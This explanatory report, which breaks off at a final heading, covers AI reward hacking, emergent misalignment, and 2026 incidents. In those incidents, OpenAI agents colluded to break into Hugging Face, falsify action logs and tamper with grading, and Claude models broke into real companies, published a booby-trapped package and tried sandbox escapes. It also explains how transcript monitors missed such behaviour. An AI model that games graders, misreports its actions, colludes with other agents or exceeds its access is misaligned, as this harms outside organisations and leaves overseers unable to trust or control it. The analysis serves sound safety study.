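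Studies of actual cheating also find no simple trend with capability. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks and never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, from the same family as R1-Zero but without its reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that, at least in this family, training a model hard on a score matters more than its general ability, but the survey does not infer any general effect of scale.

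### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Over-optimisation is dangerous because the system keeps pushing in the same wrong direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models fail in this consistent way or whether their failures are closer to random mistakes.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a consistent error, or bias. One that gives a different reading each time has an inconsistent error, or variance. Hägele and colleagues split models' errors in the same way:

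error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. To measure it, they generally asked each model the same question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included repairing software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

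The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This remained true when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

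Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors can still kill people, but they do not build on one another as the steps of a plan do, and people can often reduce them by repeating the work. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent cannot use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

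Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can also rise while a good deal of bias remains. Suppose a small model has 0.20 of error from bias and 0.20 from variance, while a larger model has 0.04 from bias and 0.12 from variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. It would also rise to 75% if bias stayed at 0.20 and variance tripled.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, objects that this technical meaning of incoherence differs from the ordinary one, and that the paper switches between the two. One critic asked Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, to consider a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but the critic doubted that this ruled out the model coherently pursuing goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein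 thought people would be in a much better position with such a model, and trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, because people really wanted a correct answer or a working repair. They acknowledge this limitation, which is the biggest one in their study. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate, since the other errors shrink as models improve. Their experiments therefore show how models fail at the right task, but not that a model given the wrong task would pursue it inconsistently.

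### The reply from understanding

A different reply is that capable systems will make fewer errors about the goal. Thorstad, whose objections to power-seeking arguments appeared in the previous section, develops this reply from a 2023 paper by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. In one classic example of a misspecified goal, an agent was scored on how few dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The agent had only the score to guide it. A language model has learned from its training text why people water tomatoes, so it can usually work out what an imperfect instruction means. Thorstad also expects broader training to leave fewer situations in which a system's goals go wrong.

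The strongest statement of the opposite view is a proof in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It concerns an agent with a fixed goal that ranks outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In the paper's example, the agent maintains the software for a power grid and scores well by having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection. A very capable agent loosens the limits that trigger those shutdowns and then alters the simulator so that its tests still pass, which risks an enormous blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never get a change accepted.

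The proof shows that making such a goal safe takes a huge amount of information. Identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer has to identify enough of them, perhaps millions or billions, that at least one is achievable. With less information, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, though a suitably limited one can still be useful.

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But a person who knows that floods and blackouts are bad can guess that a poisoned reservoir is bad too. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required would still be prohibitive. Thorstad's reply in effect denies that the groups are so separate. If language models generalise about values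 roughly as people do, the proof does not apply to them, and much of the information it requires may already be in the text they learn from.

But a system can understand what people want and still pursue the score, just as a student may know that the teacher wants the class to learn history and still memorise last year's exam answers. The same general understanding helps a model predict what a flawed scorer will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured this ability on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.10 and rarely hacked its reward. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.60 to 0.65, and versions trained to follow instructions reached 0.68 to 0.82. Safety training seems to have partly kept those versions from acting on what they knew.

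### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Research on emergent misalignment gives further reason to separate understanding from motivation. In emergent misalignment, a model learns bad behaviour in one narrow area of training and then behaves badly in unrelated areas.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the team changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers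 in up to half of cases, depending on the model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A model with half a billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and larger models did so up to 40% of the time. Greater ability gave no protection, but the rate also depended on the model family and the training data, so these figures do not establish that it rises steadily with size.

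In these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can have the same result. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in general, and when they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other misbehavior, though the model still cheated.

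A small error in a score can therefore spread to more kinds of behavior as well as have stronger effects. The extra training was brief and narrow, so these models presumably kept most of their understanding of what people want, but they used it differently. However, the rates come from models that researchers trained to misbehave, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

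### Whether understanding outpaces force

The disagreement is mainly about whether capability improves a system's grasp of the intended goal faster than it increases how hard the system pursues any remaining error. Gao's curve can illustrate this if β stands for the error in the goal the system acts on and d for how hard the system pursues that goal.

Suppose a system has α = 1, β = 0.1 and d = 4, which gives a true quality of 2.4. Its successor optimises three times as hard, so d = 12. If the error β stays the same, quality falls to −2.4, and people would have been better off with no optimisation. If better understanding halves the error, quality rises to 4.8. Quality stays at 2.4 if β falls to about 0.067, so the error has to shrink by a third to offset a threefold increase in optimisation. Nobody has measured these quantities for a modern agent, and Gao's results for two model sizes give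 no reason to assume that more capable systems automatically optimise harder.

*SpecBench* comes closest to showing both effects. On projects of the same length, stronger models had smaller gaps, as the reply from understanding predicts. But longer projects had larger gaps, and people give more capable models longer and harder work, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. If a new model narrows the gap by 10 points and users then give it projects ten times as long, the gap would grow overall, based on the trend in the worst runs.

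The reply that a capable system will understand what people meant is therefore most convincing for short tasks whose results people can check, where a misreading is less likely and easier to correct. It is weaker for long projects that people judge only by a score, and for models that developers have trained hard to maximise a score. Such a system may know what people meant and still have learned to aim for something else.

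## Agents with a narrow task that broke into real systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. OpenAI had given the agents separate hacking exercises, none of which called for an attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during similar exercises. In both cases, highly capable models had been given narrow tasks. The Claude incidents also led to something close to an experiment, in which models of broadly similar ability faced the same situation and behaved very differently.

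### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. Each one gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw offers no way to reach the flag, so those tasks have no solution.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes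 the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran both models without its usual cyber safeguards so the test would measure their full ability.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but they all installed software through the same internal service. Agents had been misusing that service since May, when one left a note there asking others to upload a missing file it needed. Some had also used it to reach the internet. In late June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs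 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### From a call for help to a break-in

Late on 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. The target program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. The agent had noticed other agents' activity on the shared service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages and worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target.

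The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. They assumed that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. Everything they did next was an attempt to fool this grader, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check.

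On 9 July a second agent with the same task but a much larger computing budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began to organise the other agents. It sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them on three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the record of the agents' actions and tampering with the grading. Agents also broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it to reach the internet more easily.

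The agents then became interested in Hugging Face because it might host records of other attempts at the test, which could reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

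At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster there by 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

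### How the goal grew

The agents thought they had to satisfy the grader to pass the test. To do that, they needed to know how the grader worked, so they wanted access to places where they might find out. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, because credentials and computing power are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test.

The agents' written reasoning supports this account. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several reasons possible per agent. The model classified 97 as looking for information about the grader or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for credentials or infrastructure more generally. Many had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help and were looking for anything useful.

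Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. One that still had a large budget hesitated, but others urged it on, and it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and expected the grader to disqualify it, so it had little to lose. But agents also helped others when doing so did nothing for their own task. The agents started with thousands of separate goals but had partly come to share one that nobody had assigned. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked as teams.

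Cooperation also made the group more capable than any of its members. One agent's discovery, shared on the message board, could raise the chance of success for hundreds of others. The formula for expected harm doesn't account for this, because it multiplies the number of runs by a chance of success as if the runs didn't affect one another.

Most of the agents did not mistake the attack for part of their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agent that vetoed it appears to have been the one that had found the way into Hugging Face. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none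 that alerted one.

The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, and METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. It could not rule out better-hidden cases.

The agents' narrow goal still limited the damage. Stealing information about the grader could help them raise their scores, but destroying Hugging Face's systems would not have. One agent found that it could restart or delete some of the company's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. A group with the same access that wanted to cause disruption could have done far more harm.

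### Limits of the investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions.

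METR also had far too much material for people to read: about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Figures that depend on the model's judgement, such as the count of 97 agents interested in the grader, are therefore less certain than the order of events, which OpenAI's own account largely matches.

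OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as METR's account, and it covers some of what METR left out. It reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The research model therefore seems to be an example of the danger described in the previous section, where a system trained hard on a score learns to pursue it in unintended ways.

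OpenAI also found that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

The setting also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this refers to the monitors it had in August, after it had studied the attack.

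### Four Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, all in exercises built by the same outside company. In each one, Claude had to find a flag on a fictional organisation's computer. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

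Anthropic describes what each model did in its September assessment:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.
- Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the company, assuming that the exercise covered it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it recognised that the users were real, downloaded their data and deleted an account.
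- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public library from which most users of the Python programming language install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them apparently run by security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a real company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the flag elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising the company's name.

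Anthropic believes the research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, so a large gap in ability does not easily explain their different responses. In its first report, in July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped without prompting. It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and its later tests justified that warning.

### Recognising a real target

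Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

This could have been an honest mistake, so Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way. The model was capable of recognising a real system, but its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

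Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic reran the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding clear signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of the reruns.

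The research model took the question of whether the internet was real more seriously. It ran tests but reached the wrong answer, and it later admitted that its reasoning had been biased. But its decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment it recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

How reassuring a 5.5% chance of stopping is depends on how the model would behave over a longer run. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within about 410. But a model that ignored the company's name once might keep ignoring it and never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

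Anthropic got much better results when it changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The research model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also been inclined to stop but could not. Together with the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, these cases suggest that an agent with an impossible task and no permission to fail is especially likely to look for a solution where it should not.

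### One exercise, several models

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents. In one simulation, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another simulation, a model working on ordinary programming tasks could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

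| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 comes close to testing what happens when a model's propensity for harm changes while its capability stays high. Both models had the same task and the same access, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable model in the set. Yet it took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. If harmful runs did equal damage on average, Mythos 5.1 would cause about 40% as much harm as Mythos 5 in this exercise. Its greater capability would cancel out the improvement only if its harmful runs did about two and a half times as much damage on average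 as those of Mythos 5.

But the models differ in more than propensity. Anthropic trained them on different mixtures of tasks, so it is impossible to tell from the results which difference mattered. The absolute rates are also uncertain. An AI system ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Customers would also use the generally available models with safeguards that these tests left out.

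A deeper problem is that the exercises were simulations. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. A model that is good at spotting simulations might behave badly only in tests. Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt this, since it was just as sure that the real internet was fake.

Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack comes closer to isolating propensity. Anthropic made the hacking easy so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat, which attacked in 38% of runs. The variant had been trained on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It shares the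 same origins as the ordinary Opus 4.8, so the extra training is the most likely cause of the difference. The 38% figure is rough, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, and it comes from a single variant that Anthropic made misaligned on purpose.

Mythos 5's training provides similar evidence. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version without them because it worried that the exercises made the model lazy and its employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. A later comparison rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version with more of this training scored about 2.8, and the released model scored about 4.1.

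### Access, goals or both

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. But by September Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they reasoned in a biased way and recklessly put their task ahead of avoiding harm. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

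These two conclusions are compatible. Mythos 5 could not have published its package on the real PyPI without internet access, but even with that access, a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real target would have done little or no harm. Blaming only the access or only the model therefore leaves out a way to prevent the next incident.

An agent's access is easier to correct afterward than its reasoning. An engineer can close a connection in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The Claude models had also relied on basic techniques such as trying weak passwords, so the open connection mattered more than exceptional skill. OpenAI's case also offers some support for restricting access. When one of its agents broke out of the inner layer of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, the network controls blocked it. The agent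 got through using the shared software service, which OpenAI has since removed from that environment. The principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, would have let the agents install software without giving them a place to leave one another messages.

But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by finding flaws that nobody knew about. When a barrier can fail this way, how likely the agents are to try to escape matters much more.

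Models with the same access behaved differently, which is evidence that goals matter. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in an exercise where Mythos 5 tried in more than half of its runs. Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version trained to cheat often did. In the real incidents, the misalignment lay mainly in what the models were willing to do to reach their goals, none of which seemed sinister. Anthropic found no sign that Claude pursued anything beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents did work together and tamper with records, but mostly for the sake of a test score.

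The more capable a model was, the more protection the other two factors had to provide. A model that could not break into anything would have caused no harm, even with an open connection and a reckless attitude. Anthropic and OpenAI are both adding more monitoring for models that can break into systems, so that one failure does not lead directly to another. Anthropic found that its recently built monitors for blocking sandbox escapes reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor reached the same conclusion. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

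## Simple automated systems that did great harm

The models that broke into Hugging Face and other companies in 2026 were among the most capable in the world, but a system doesn't need much intelligence to do great harm. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX could only move one part of the aircraft, yet it contributed to crashes that killed 346 people. Other simple programs have crashed computers across a national research network, disabled cash machines and cost a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars.

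### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals decision that upheld his conviction for releasing it, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

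Several copies of the worm would have slowed a computer down, so the worm normally skipped any computer that already had one. Morris worried that people would keep the worm out by making their computers falsely report that they already had a copy. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven, but he underestimated how often copies would reach the same computer. If that happened seven times a week, the computer would gain one extra copy, which its next shutdown, usually within a week or two, would remove. At 700 times a day, it would gain 100 extra copies a day.

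Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the message arrived too late because the worm's traffic had clogged the network.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reports that the usual figure of 6,000 came from applying an estimated infection rate of 10% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole Internet (GAO, 1989). A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500.

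The Morris worm did not need intelligence to spread widely, because it could copy itself. It had four fixed ways of getting into a computer and could infect only two types of machine, but thousands of those machines had the same weaknesses. Morris had already found these weaknesses, so the worm only had to repeat the same attacks.

The worm could also have done much more damage. It did not destroy files or reveal passwords, and the main harm was lost time. Computer experts told GAO that, with a few changes, it could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. Morris's aims therefore limited the damage he caused by mistake.

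### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, was only 376 bytes long, shorter than a typical paragraph. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) used monitored traffic to estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

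Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so a program that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows about a thousandfold in 85 seconds. The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes, as if each had started on one machine and nothing had slowed it down.

| Infected machines | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43 seconds | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 1,024 | 1 minute 25 seconds | 6 hours 10 minutes |
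| 32,768 | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 9 hours 15 minutes |

Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on this kind of growth. Moore and colleagues give the doubling time as 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. At 7.5 seconds, one infected machine would become about 2,600 in 85 seconds, and at 9.5 seconds about 500.

Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each one without waiting for a reply. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 57,000 would succeed. In the early phase, an infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average, enough to infect a new machine roughly every 14 seconds. Each newly infected machine then did the same, so by this rough calculation the total would double about every ten seconds. This speed let Slammer spread quickly without any way to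 tell which machines were vulnerable.

Speed and a large number of identical targets made up for the worm's lack of intelligence. Even its random-number generator was faulty, so many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. This hardly mattered, because other copies reached the parts that any one copy missed.

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, and most of the harm came from the volume of its traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports cancelled flights, problems with elections, and failures of some of Bank of America's cash machines and of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The researchers expected that the effects would have been far worse if the worm had carried a destructive program or exploited a more widespread flaw.

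Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier. If 90% of the owners who hadn't installed it had done so, Slammer would have had about 7,500 targets instead of 75,000. Each copy would also have taken ten times as long to find a target, so infections would have doubled about every 85 seconds.

Every machine a worm infects makes its own attempts to infect others, so each success adds to the number of runs in the formula for expected harm. The total harm can therefore be very large even when each attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

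### Knight Capital's trading software

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

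The software split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Years before, Knight had stopped using one of the software's functions but had left the code in place. That code had used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether the old function still worked.

In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the trading software, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept sending more orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

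Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, which is about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted, or more than $2 million for each of the 212 orders.

The fault was trivial, and the software had no understanding of markets. It could do so much damage because Knight let it spend the firm's money, at more than a thousand trades a second, without anyone's approval. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading.

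People also failed to make up for the software's lack of judgement. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

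These cases show that simple systems can do great harm, but not that they can cause a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues set the threshold for a national-level event at $1.4 billion. A $460 million loss is severe for one firm, but it is about a third of that threshold, and the highest estimate for the Morris worm is less than 1% of it.

### Whether harm has followed capability

Three well-known disasters are too few to show whether simple systems are generally as dangerous as capable ones. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, examines many more cases and concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". It criticises policies that use computing power as a stand-in for capability and capability as a predictor of harm.

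The data came from the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,200 incidents. CSET had already examined more than 200 of them in detail, and Hoffmann used these to identify six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and use of a working system in an unsuitable setting. Because the earlier incidents were not selected at random, Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200. Errors and other failures by AI systems were the most common cause, contributing to 89 of them.

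Many of the examples involve software that does only one job. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take an English test required for a British visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much. Poor software became a serious danger because people trusted it and a government had the power to deport people.

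However, the study does not calculate a correlation or measure the capability of the systems involved. Its evidence for the claim is that many incidents involved specialised systems. This evidence supports the study's later, more cautious statement that an AI system's tendency to do harm "is not always tied to its capabilities", but it cannot show how strong the connection is.

A database of incidents leaves out the systems that caused none, so it can't show how likely each kind of system is to cause an incident. Suppose that 100,000 simple systems cause 150 incidents and 1,000 advanced systems cause 50. Simple systems then account for three-quarters of the incidents, but an advanced system is about 33 times as likely to cause one.

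Counting incidents also gives small harms as much weight as large ones, so a single wrongful arrest would count the same as a scheme that affected thousands of people. Hoffmann also acknowledges that the database depends on press reports, which favour dramatic or topical events. This bias may weaken the evidence for the study's conclusion, since journalists are more likely to miss undramatic harm from ordinary software that is unsuited to its task.

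The study appeared in October 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. Including them would barely change its totals, because the attack on Hugging Face would count as one incident, the same as a biased search result. But capability mattered in those break-ins, since a weaker model could not have carried them out.

The three disasters fit well with Hoffmann's claim that the context and manner in which people use a system predict harm better than its capability does. None of the programs would have done much damage on a computer without a network connection or a trading account. The study is therefore good evidence that regulators should not ignore simple systems, but it tells us little about how much harm the most capable ones could do.

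### Where the harm stops

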